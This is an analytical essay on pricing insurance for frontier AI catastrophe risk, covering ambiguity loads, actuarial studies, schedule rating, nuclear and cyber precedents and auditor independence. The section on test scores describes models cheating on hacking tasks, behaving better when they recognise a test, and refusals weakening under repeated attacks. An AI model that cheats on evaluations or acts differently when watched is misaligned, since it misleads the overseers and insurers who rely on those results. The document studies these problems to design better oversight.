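Ambiguity normally shrinks as an insurer collects data, but for rare events this takes decades. A common way to do the updating starts from a Beta(a, b) distribution, which treats the initial opinion as if it came from a years with a loss and b years without one. After n further years without a loss, the estimate is:

estimate = a ÷ (a + b + n)

An agency that starts from Beta(1, 99) has an initial estimate of 1%, and five loss-free years lower it to 1/105, or 0.95%. A second agency starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing. Its initial estimate is 50%, and the same five years lower it to 0.5/6, or 8.3%. The pure premium would be $95 million for the first agency and $833 million for the second, although both have seen the same evidence. Even after 50 loss-free years, the estimates would still differ, at 0.67% and 0.98%.

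Five years without a catastrophe would also barely reduce the panel's disagreement. The probability of such a period is 99.5% if the most relaxed expert is right and 86% if the most alarmed one is. An agency that began by trusting all four experts equally would lower its average estimate from 1.1% to 1.03%, reducing the premium by about $7 million.

A loss would change the estimate far more. If one happened in the fifth year, the estimate that started at 1% would nearly double, to 1.9%. But these calculations assume that the probability stays the same from year to year. A loss-free year with today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones, so five such years should probably lower the estimate even less than calculated.

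### How actuaries price ambiguity

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, analysed survey answers from 469 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America. The actuaries had to price a one-year warranty on a computer component that would cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts had tested the component and agreed on the chance of a breakdown. Others got the same number as a best estimate, but were told that the experts disagreed and that they should not feel confident in it. In some versions the breakdowns were independent, and in others either every computer failed or none did.

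The researchers divided the expected loss by each quoted price and averaged the results. Turning those averages upside down gives the approximate price per dollar of expected loss:

| Breakdowns | Precise probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| All computers or none | $1.67 | $2.78 |

Ambiguity raised prices by about half for independent breakdowns and by two-thirds when all the computers would fail together. In the version most like an AI catastrophe, which combined ambiguity, total correlation and a probability of 0.1%, the actuaries wanted more than $4 per dollar of expected loss. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, five of them in the ambiguous, correlated case, where standard theory gives no reason for a load.

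Few of the actuaries seem to have used a formula. Of the 70 who wrote down their reasoning, 20 charged the expected loss and 30 raised it without explaining by how much. Fifteen applied an explicit adjustment, including one who multiplied by 1.25 as a "conf factor". In a follow-up interview, another actuary said he would refuse a correlated, ambiguous 10% risk or want a premium "near 100 cents to the dollar". Other surveys found the same aversion to ambiguity among underwriters and reinsurers.

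Experts can be uncertain together, or each can be sure of a different number. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, separated the two in an experiment with 80 American insurance professionals, most of them actuaries. They priced cover against a $100,000 loss to a home from fire, flood or a hurricane, using advice from two modelling firms. The typical one-year premiums, averaged over the three hazards, were:

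| Advice from the two firms | Premium | Compared with agreement on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | |
| Both say between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 | 25% more |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | 30% more |

Insurers charged slightly more overall when estimates conflicted than when they shared the same imprecision, but chance could explain the difference. They charged more for conflict on floods and hurricanes, though not significantly more, and 8% less on fires.

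The 25% and 30% probably overstate the aversion to ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues treated 1% as the fair probability in all three cases because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. The arithmetic mean is 1.25%, which by itself justifies a premium 25% higher. Measured against the arithmetic mean, the typical mark-up was 28% when the firms agreed, 28% when both gave a range, and 33% when they conflicted. The researchers also checked their results using the arithmetic mean, but they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correction, the average margin is still higher under ambiguity ($857 for a range and $823 for conflict, against $632 when the firms agreed), though by less than they reported. The warranty survey is better evidence on this point because its actuaries had the same best estimate in both versions.

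In both studies the actuaries priced imaginary contracts, with none of their employers' money at stake. Several of those who priced the warranty complained that nobody had told them how much the company could afford to lose.

### A premium based on the risk of ruin

The amount a company can afford to lose is the starting point for Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*. Their insurer maximises its expected profit but must also satisfy a survival constraint, meaning that the chance of losses exceeding its capital must not be above a set limit. European insurance rules set this limit at 0.5% a year. If a new contract forces the insurer to hold more capital, the customer pays for it:

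premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital

When models disagree about the chance of ruin, the insurer takes the highest and the lowest estimate and gives the highest a weight of α, between 0 and 1. It then holds the smallest amount of capital, Z, that satisfies:

α × (highest estimate of the chance that losses exceed Z) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate) ≤ ruin limit

At α = 1 the insurer prepares for the most alarming model, and at α = 0 for the most reassuring one. If the models are spread evenly around a central one, an insurer with α = 0.5 is neutral towards ambiguity. The expected loss is the average over the models, weighted by how much the insurer believes each one, so it doesn't depend on α.

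In the simplest case, models agree on how much losses vary around their average but disagree about the average itself, and the insurer considers every value in the range equally likely. For a contract that stands alone, the load for ambiguity then works out as:

load = y ÷ (1 + y) × (2α − 1) × half the range

Here y is the cost of capital. If model estimates of the average yearly loss from ordinary AI failures range from $1 billion to $3 billion, an insurer with α = 0.75 and y = 8% would add about $37 million to the premium. At α = 0.5 it would add nothing, and below that it would give a discount.

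### Hurricanes in Florida and Dominica

*Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) applied this rule to wind damage to about 5 million homes in Florida. It used 15 models of hurricane activity and assumed that the insurer had to hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, at a capital cost of 10%. An insurer that relied on a single model would charge between $8.8 billion and $16.3 billion a year, depending on the model. With all 15 models and α at 0.5, the yearly premium was $11.3 billion, of which only $3.8 billion was expected loss. At α = 1, the premium rose to $13.6 billion.

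They also priced cover for 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, where the ambiguity came from six sets of assumptions about how well the houses would withstand wind. The expected loss was about $185,000, and the premium at α = 0.5 was about $934,000, five times as much. Raising α to 1 added 43% to the premium.

Insurers often avoid this choice by blending the models into one. They can average the models' probabilities for each size of loss (frequency blending) or the models' losses at each probability (severity blending). In Florida and Dominica, both methods gave lower premiums than α = 0.5, so the insurer priced as if it had little aversion to ambiguity or even sought it. Frequency blending would have needed a mark-up of at least 15% in Florida and 30% in Dominica to reach the α = 0.5 premium. Blending gives lower premiums because an alarming model counts for only a fifteenth of a blend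 of 15, whereas α = 0.5 gives it half the weight.

But the word "sought" is accurate only if an α of 0.5 is neutral, which is true only when the models are symmetrical. In both hurricane cases the most pessimistic model was an outlier, and the AI panel is lopsided in the same way. The plain average of the panel's four estimates, 1.1%, corresponds to an α of about 0.34, but an agency that used this average would not be seeking ambiguity.

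### The rule applied to the $10 billion layer

If an insurer covers only this developer, any covered event uses up the whole $10 billion layer, so an insurer with less capital than that would go bankrupt. Under a ruin limit of 0.5%, the insurer needs no capital if the weighted chance of an event, based on the panel's range of 0.1% to 3%, is within the limit. Otherwise it must hold $10 billion.

The weighted chance is α × 3% + (1 − α) × 0.1%, which reaches 0.5% when α is 0.4 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.14. Above that value of α, the capital costs $800 million a year at 8%, more than seven times the average pure premium and well over twice the pure premium of the most alarmed expert.

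The formulas that Dietz and Walker derive for particular cases, and Dietz and Niehörster's description of the rule, average the two models' losses at the ruin limit instead of their probabilities. For this layer the low estimate implies a loss of zero at that limit and the high one a loss of $10 billion, so the capital is α × $10 billion. The choice between the two versions makes an enormous difference:

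| α | Weighted probability | Load, averaging probabilities | Load, averaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39% | $0 | $80 million |
| 0.2 | 0.68% | $800 million | $160 million |
| 0.5 | 1.55% | $800 million | $400 million |
| 1 | 3.00% | $800 million | $800 million |

The insurer would still need the $800 million if all four experts agreed on 1.1%, because it would break the same limit, so the sum is not purely a charge for ambiguity. It would need none of that capital if they all agreed on 0.4%. Disagreement matters here only because it can move the weighted figure across the limit.

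A real insurer would also cover other risks and could use the same capital to back several of them. At the opening example's ratio of $100 million of capital for each $1 billion of cover, this layer would need $1 billion of capital and the load would be $80 million. But the insurer can share capital this way only if the other risks would not produce losses in the same year, which is doubtful if they include other AI developers or shares in technology companies.

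By comparison, an actuary who added 25% would charge about $28 million on top of the $110 million. The load from the theory is about 29 times the actuary's, almost as large as the thirtyfold difference between the panel's highest and lowest estimates.

### Whether a public premium should include the load

If a private insurer provides the cover, it has good reason to charge for capital, because somebody has to put up the money and forgo other uses for it. Without that charge, the insurer would refuse the business or take it with too little capital to pay the victims of a catastrophe.

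But competition might not produce an adequate load. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated six insurers over 50 years and let them choose an α of 0, 0.5 or 1 each year. When every insurer had to use 0, premiums were lowest and bankruptcies most common. Requiring them all to use 1 gave the market the most capital, but competing insurers could not sustain this because a rival with a lower α could undercut them. A regulator could stop the undercutting by setting the capital requirement itself.

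Supporters of a load can also point out that paying for uncertainty gives a developer a reason to open its models to testers and share its incident records. But a premium based on the arithmetic mean already provides some of that incentive. If new evidence persuaded the most alarmed expert to lower their estimate from 3% to 1%, the mean would fall from 1.1% to 0.6% and the developer would save $50 million even without a load.

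The load itself gives a more erratic incentive. With α at 0.5 and the lowest estimate at 0.1%, the developer would save nothing on capital until the highest estimate fell to 0.9%, and would then save $800 million at once. The whole field also shares some of the uncertainty. No single developer can establish how often terrorists will try to use AI, or how an escaped system would behave, so a load on that part of the uncertainty is a charge for being in the industry.

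The strongest objection applies when the state provides the cover. A government doesn't need to keep $10 billion in reserve, because it can borrow the money if a catastrophe happens. The whole layer comes to about $30 per American. Some of private insurers' reasons for adding a load also disappear. Hogarth and Kunreuther mention the winner's curse: when several insurers bid using uncertain estimates, the winner has probably underestimated the risk, so each adds a margin. A compulsory state scheme doesn't need this margin because it has no competitors.

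With the load, the developer would pay $910 million a year for an expected loss of $110 million. It might abandon a model whose benefits exceeded its expected harm. It would also be willing to spend $500 million a year on studies that led the experts to agree on 0.4%, even if the studies prevented no catastrophes.

A defender of the public load could reply that taxpayers carry the same risk as private investors would, and that cheap government borrowing only hides it. This argument has some merit for losses large enough to strain a national budget. Dietz and Walker note that decision rules like theirs are usually meant for an individual or a social planner, and they leave open whether it is rational for a company to follow one. So a government could reasonably be averse to ambiguity. But Dietz and Walker's premium charges for the risk of ruin, and a $10 billion payout would not ruin a large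 state.

The load is a poor substitute for a charge on expected harm above the layer, because the two have little to do with each other. That harm may be much larger than the harm within the layer. Yet a developer whose risk everybody put at 0.4% would pay no load, even if its disasters were the most likely to grow into trillions of dollars of damage.

The better rule is to charge for capital only where someone holds it. A state scheme would charge the average expected loss, plus a surcharge for uncertainty that the developer could remove but hasn't, such as uncertainty caused by its refusal to let outsiders test its safeguards.

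### Manufacturing agreement or doubt

A load based on the highest and lowest estimates depends on very few people. Dietz and Niehörster found that leaving out any one of their Florida models made little difference to the premium unless that model was one of the two extremes. A developer that wants a lower premium therefore has a reason to discredit the expert with the highest estimate. If α is 0.4 and the developer persuades the agency that the expert who said 3% is unqualified, the weighted chance falls from 1.26% to 0.46%, which eliminates the $800 million load. The average also falls, to 0.47%, which cuts the pure premium by another $63 million.

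Openly attacking a critic might backfire. A less visible way to lower the load is to pay for several studies that share an event tree and assumptions about attackers. Their estimates will be close together, and an agency that takes agreement as a sign of knowledge will lower the load, even though the studies are effectively repeats of one study.

A developer can also gain by creating doubt. If every expert says 0.6%, the insurer has to hold the full $10 billion. If the developer then presents just one credible-looking model that estimates 0.1%, the weighted chance at α = 0.5 drops to 0.35% and the load disappears, even though the experts now disagree more. The load would disappear at any α below 0.8.

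People who want a higher premium can do the reverse. If every estimate is 0.4%, a competitor could commission one of 3%, which would add $800 million to the developer's bill at α = 0.5. A private insurer might also welcome the higher estimate if it could collect the load without setting the capital aside. Whoever approves the premium should check that the insurer holds the capital.

An agency can make all this harder by choosing its experts and models before it sees their estimates, and by counting studies that share a method as one study. It could measure disagreement by the spread of the middle 80% of estimates, so that no single estimate determines the load, although that requires a panel much larger than four. It should also ask why a range has narrowed. A lower charge makes sense if testers have spent six months failing to break a developer's safeguards, but not if the only change is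 that the most worried expert has left the panel.

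## Premium credits and surcharges for safety practices

If testers try for six months to break a developer's safeguards without success, the developer should pay a lower premium, but someone has to decide how much lower. Insurers often set such discounts and surcharges by schedule rating, which adjusts a standard premium by listed percentages for specific characteristics of the customer. An AI insurer could use a schedule to charge careful developers less if it can tell which ones are careful.

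### How a rating schedule works

The insurer starts from the standard premium it would charge an average customer of the same size. A schedule lists features of the customer and the largest credit or surcharge for each. A typical American schedule for general liability allows up to 10% either way for the condition of the premises, 10% for equipment, and 6% for the selection and training of employees. The underwriter chooses a figure within each range, adds them up and applies the total to the standard premium. She has to record her reasons so that the state regulator can check whether she treats similar customers alike. States also cap the total, commonly at 25% in either direction, though some allow 40% or more.

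Suppose that loads raise the illustrative $50 million pure premium to a standard premium of $65 million. An underwriter might give a developer 8% off for strong safeguards and 6% off for protecting its model from theft, then add 4% because it reports incidents slowly. The net credit of 10% would lower the premium to $58.5 million.

With a 25% cap, the best developer pays $48.75 million and the worst $81.25 million, or 1.67 times as much. Their true risks could differ far more. If one has a 0.1% annual chance of a covered loss and the other 1%, their expected losses are $10 million and $100 million. The safer developer then pays almost five times its expected loss, while the riskier one pays less than its own. If the riskier developer could become as safe as its rival for $40 million a year, doing so would cut its expected loss by $90 million but its premium by only $32.5 million, so it would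 save money by not making the change. The cap would have to be about 82% for premiums to differ tenfold, as the risks do in this example.

Regulators have good reason to keep caps tight, because an underwriter with wide discretion can give discounts to customers she wants to keep and call them safety credits. The standard premium is a better place to charge for large differences. If the agency's event tree shows that one developer's model is much easier to steal, the agency should raise its estimate of that developer's probability of a loss. The schedule can then cover what the tree leaves out, as long as nobody counts the same weakness twice.

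### Inspections of nuclear plants

Nuclear insurers have priced plants individually for decades, despite having almost no accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool, uses its site inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers' engineering reports have made premiums differ by up to about 40%.

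*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that the factor correlates with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. This is evidence that the insurers' engineers see roughly what other inspectors see, but not that any of them can predict accidents. Their assessments may not be fully independent, because American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that the pool stays in contact with both bodies to avoid duplicating work.

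The premiums are also too small to explain much of the industry's behaviour. The average liability premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a 40% difference would be $440,000 a year. A large reactor that sells 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at $40 each takes in $960,000 a day. Its owner therefore has a far stronger reason to avoid an unplanned shutdown than to earn a credit.

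Nuclear operators also have reasons to watch one another. If a severe accident exhausts the first layer of insurance, every operator in the pool can owe up to $158 million per reactor towards the damage. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, can demand ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, though the credit rating agency AM Best says it has never done so. NEIL also employs engineers to help its members prevent losses.

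NEIL requires its members to join INPO, which gives the inspectors influence that a premium credit could not. In a case Trout describes, a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. For an AI mutual, requiring members to accept inspection might therefore matter more than the size of the credits.

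American nuclear plants improved over 20 years on every indicator that INPO and the regulator track, and their modelled risk fell by a factor of three to seven, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*. The report comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, which attributes the lower risk to fewer operating problems and more reliable equipment. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers a good part of the credit. But regulators, INPO and the insurers were all pressing the plants to improve during those years, so we cannot tell from the record how much the premiums contributed.

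Trout also argues that nuclear insurers judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas the Reactor Safety Study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. But premiums include loads, so the insurers may have believed in a lower probability than their prices implied. At one accident in 400 reactor-years, American plants should also have had about 12 more serious accidents since Three Mile Island, yet no core has melted in that time. Even if insurers get the industry's average risk right, they can still put the surcharges on the wrong plants.

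### Fire departments and building codes

American property insurers buy two kinds of grades for towns, and Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI agents. The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a 1915 schedule, scores a town out of 105.5 points on its emergency communications, fire department, water supply and fire prevention. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well a town adopts and enforces building codes. Homeowners in a town with a better fire grade pay lower premiums.

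Trout and colleagues say that the discounts exist "because the schedules work", and they cite a finding by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That finding is about the codes, not the grades. Strong roofs can be well worth the money even if the schedule grades towns inaccurately, for example by giving them credit for inspectors who rarely visit building sites. To test the grades, an insurer would have to compare claims from similar houses in differently graded towns after the same storm.

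Conversely, a feature can predict losses without affecting them. If careful AI developers tended to publish longer safety reports, report length would help an insurer identify them. But once the insurer gave a credit for length, every developer would write a long report, and length would no longer predict losses. A good schedule item has to both predict losses and improve safety, so that developers who pursue the credit reduce the danger.

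### What cyber insurers learned

Cyber insurance is a harder and more relevant test, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. But cyber insurers can learn from thousands of customers and many claims, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a control halves a yearly incident rate of 10%, an insurer needs about 430 companies with the control and another 430 without it.

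Insurers traditionally asked customers to complete a long questionnaire about their security. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), software that monitors each computer for signs of attack, and reliable backups.

In 2023, the broker Marsh compared companies' questionnaire answers with their claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were about six times less likely to have had an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which insurers had emphasized much more, were only about 1.4 times less likely. Marsh and the security-rating firm Bitsight also found that companies with worse results on outside scans had more incidents. These are correlations, and companies that automate their settings probably have better security teams in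 general. Still, the results suggest that questionnaires and scans contain some information about risk, and that insurers had not given the most weight to the most informative answers.

Trout and colleagues rank the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that selecting customers carefully and helping them with security reduce claims.

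But ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and the worst. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five and the worst five would still differ by about 53 points on average. Luck probably matters more in bad years, since a few large claims can ruin one insurer's results and leave another's unaffected. A stronger test would be whether the insurers in the top 25% one year tend to be there again the next. Trout and colleagues do note that some specialist insurers known for their security services, such as Beazley, report similarly low loss ratios.

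They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose over four years by around 70% for insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. Insurers' requirements may have caused some of that difference, but insurers also turn away careless applicants, which would produce a gap even if no customer improved its security.

### Whether insurers can price one company's risk

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers mostly failed to connect a customer's premium to its security. They think this record should discourage anyone who hopes that premiums will make AI safer. Insurers can learn from a questionnaire whether a company uses encryption, but seldom how the company has configured it. They therefore set most premiums by revenue and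 industry, and a company that invested in security often saw little or no reduction. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers.

Insurers could have used better inspections, but they feared losing customers to less intrusive competitors. They also had trouble learning from their own claims. The lawyers they hired to manage an incident sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse with AI, because the systems are more complex, many incidents stay hidden, and experts disagree more about which safeguards work.

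In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout accepts that pricing a single AI company's risk will be very hard. He replies that crude prices still help because they affect how much risky activity a company undertakes, even if they don't affect how carefully it does so. In the illustrative case, if the standard premium is proportional to training compute, a developer that uses half as much compute saves $32.5 million, and the insurer doesn't need to know anything about its safeguards. Trout considers this a substantial benefit because he thinks competition makes developers build and release systems too fast as well as too carelessly.

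He also cites cyber insurers' overall results in 2017, when they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims even though the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers $3 billion. He acknowledges that this is little evidence of whether they charged the right customers more. Payouts were also low partly because policies excluded or limited the worst losses.

The two sides disagree less about schedule rating than their papers' titles suggest. Trout defends the exposure base but concedes most of the case against the credits. Trout's argument also depends on the exposure base being a good measure of danger, but training compute doesn't account for weak security or careless release.

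Trout's other answer is for insurers to refuse cover to anyone who lacks a basic safeguard. Cyber insurers now widely require multi-factor authentication, and he suggests that AI insurers could require particular defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads. Insurers then don't have to calculate the right credit. But a requirement gives developers no reason to do more than the minimum, and an insurer that can't tell which safeguards work may require the wrong ones.

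Some of Schwarcz and Wolff's reasons would not apply to a compulsory scheme for a few large developers. A cyber insurer cannot spend $100,000 inspecting a customer that pays $5,000, and if it tries, the customer can leave. Five developers paying $65 million each would bring in $325 million a year, and 2% of that would provide $6.5 million for inspections. The developers could not escape the inspections by switching insurers. The agency could also require them to record after every incident which safeguards had been in place. But the agency still would not know which safeguards prevent catastrophes, and with so few developers it would take a very long time to learn this from claims.

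### A candidate schedule for AI developers

Three existing instruments could supply items for an AI schedule. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer. It covers subjects including security, safety, reliability and accountability, and combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to grade the leading developers on matters such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. SaferAI rates how well each developer identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, based largely on the developer's published policies.

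An agency could combine them like this, with invented weights that add up to the 25% cap:

| Feature | Largest credit or surcharge | Kind of evidence | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly the developer detects, stops and reports serious incidents | 7% | Outcome | New records |
| How well safeguards hold up against outside testers | 7% | Test result | AIUC-1 |
| How well the model is protected in simulated thefts | 5% | Test result | New tests |
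| Risk limits, and a plan for when a model reaches them | 3% | Paperwork | SaferAI's ratings |
| Whistleblowing policy and public disclosure | 3% | Paperwork | AI Safety Index |

The first item is the only real outcome. It rewards responding quickly to incidents rather than having few of them, because a surcharge for each incident would encourage developers to hide them. It would have given OpenAI a financial reason to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion sooner.

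The last two items are paperwork, worth up to $3.9 million a year on the standard premium. These items carry little weight because a developer could earn that credit with a few well-written documents. The agency could make them more informative by running an unannounced drill to see whether staff halt a model that exceeds a limit, or by checking what happened to the last ten internal complaints. Trout and colleagues suggest checking human supervision in a similar way, by recording how often people override an AI system and whether it accepts their corrections.

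The three instruments were also built for other purposes. AIUC-1 is mainly for businesses that sell or use AI agents, whose typical losses are much smaller than $11 billion. The index and the ratings inform the public about developers' safety practices, and a public grade can be useful even if it doesn't precisely measure the probability of a loss. Nobody has shown, or could yet have shown, that a better result on any of the three predicts fewer catastrophes.

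The agency can get some of the weights from its event tree. In the blackout scenario, attackers had a 20% chance of tricking the model into helping and a separate 12.5% chance of obtaining a stolen copy, so the chance that at least one route worked was 30%. If the developer made theft impossible, that chance would fall to 20%, and the scenario's share of the pure premium would fall from $18 million to $12 million. The $6 million saving is about 9% of the standard premium.

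A schedule that simply adds up credits can give too much for theft protection when a developer's safeguards are poor. Suppose attackers can trick another developer's model 90% of the time. By the same calculation, making theft impossible would lower the chance that at least one route works from 91.25% to 90%, which is worth only $750,000. A fixed 9% credit would still give this developer almost $6 million. The agency should make the credit for theft protection depend on the score for safeguards.

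Staff are harder to score. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information an underwriter can gather is who manages AI risk, what powers they have and what their record is. That seems right, since an engineer with the authority to stop a release can deal with problems that no schedule lists. But two underwriters would judge the same staff differently, and a surcharge based on that judgement would be the easiest kind for a developer to challenge.

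### Why test scores can mislead

Almost half of the points in this schedule depend on tests, which have the advantage of measuring the current system instead of last year's losses. But test scores also depend on the testers' choices. In 2026, METR published three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and which one applies depends on how testers score attempts in which the model cheated.

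The way testers count cheating can change a premium. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. It solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if testers exclude those attempts. If the schedule adds a surcharge for dangerous abilities above 60%, the model avoids it only when cheating counts as failure. Cheating would then lower the premium, even though a system that looks for ways around its instructions may be more dangerous than one that doesn't. The agency should decide how to count cheating before the test and score it separately as a warning sign.

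Testing with single attempts can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. If a model gives dangerous help on 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting it at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and persistence may help the attacker further. Trout and colleagues warn that a model that refuses the first request often becomes less resistant by the tenth. The event tree requires the probability that a determined attacker eventually succeeds, which single-attempt tests don't measure.

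The most serious problem is that models may recognise tests, as Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2.8% of tests. An agency that put this figure into its event tree would be using less than a third of the true rate. The error would also favour more capable models if they are better at recognising tests.

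Repeating the test does not help, because the model can detect later tests as easily as the first. The agency could make its tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary service. If the model breaks rules three times as often in service as in testing, the agency should not give a credit for the test. This comparison works for common, minor misbehaviour, but there may be no service records of behaviour that would appear only in a rare and dangerous situation.

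Developers can cause a similar error by training a model on the tests, even without intending to deceive. Trout and colleagues suggest that auditors test a system, give the company time to fix the problems they find, and then test it again. This is a sensible way to reduce losses, but if the second round uses the same attacks, the company can pass by blocking only those. The agency should run the second round with attacks the developer has not seen and base the credit on those results.

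## Keeping the auditors independent

Testing a model with unseen attacks helps the premium setter only if the auditor reports what it finds. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor that reports many faults may therefore lose the client to one that reports fewer.

A premium credit gives developers a stronger reason to seek a lenient auditor. Under the 25% cap in the illustrative schedule, the best-rated developer pays $32.5 million a year less than the worst-rated one. If an audit costs $1.3 million, a developer could pay a lenient auditor double and still save far more than the fee. Even without a bribe, an auditor that works for all five developers has a reason to be lenient, because offending one of them could cost it a fifth of its income.

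### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken.

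The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
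- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of those plants too, which let them compare the two systems:

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
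|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings. An invented reading in that range makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The new system reduced the auditors' share to 39%, still well above the 14% that back-checks found at the same plants.

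A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

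The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants with readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants with readings under one and a half times the limit.

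The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively put the cost of the package at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

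### How far this applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they were rotated and could be decertified, so an AI scheme should not rely on those two safeguards alone. It should also make any developer without a valid audit pay the full surcharge. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of the plants filed no report, and the researchers suspect that some of the dirtiest plants avoided filing on purpose.

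A premium might work better than Gujarat's penalties did in one respect, because under a rating schedule it can rise for moderate weaknesses as well as extreme ones. An average developer would therefore also gain by improving.

An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution measurement because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave dangerous help in 5% of 200 attempts, and a repeat test of 200 attempts finds 8%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time, so the agency could not use it to accuse the auditor of misreporting. With 2,000 attempts in each test, chance would almost never produce such a gap. More attempts would not help the agency check the auditor's judgements, such as whether managers would delay a release after a bad test result.

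The other difference is the small number of companies. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms took part. If only three firms are qualified to audit a frontier developer, the developer can cultivate all three and so have a relationship with whichever one it is assigned. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

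Four contributors to the insurance report by Trout and colleagues work for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, and others work for OpenAI and Anthropic. It makes sense to consult all of them about standards, but they already know one another, which shows how hard it would be to find an expert with no ties to the developers.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

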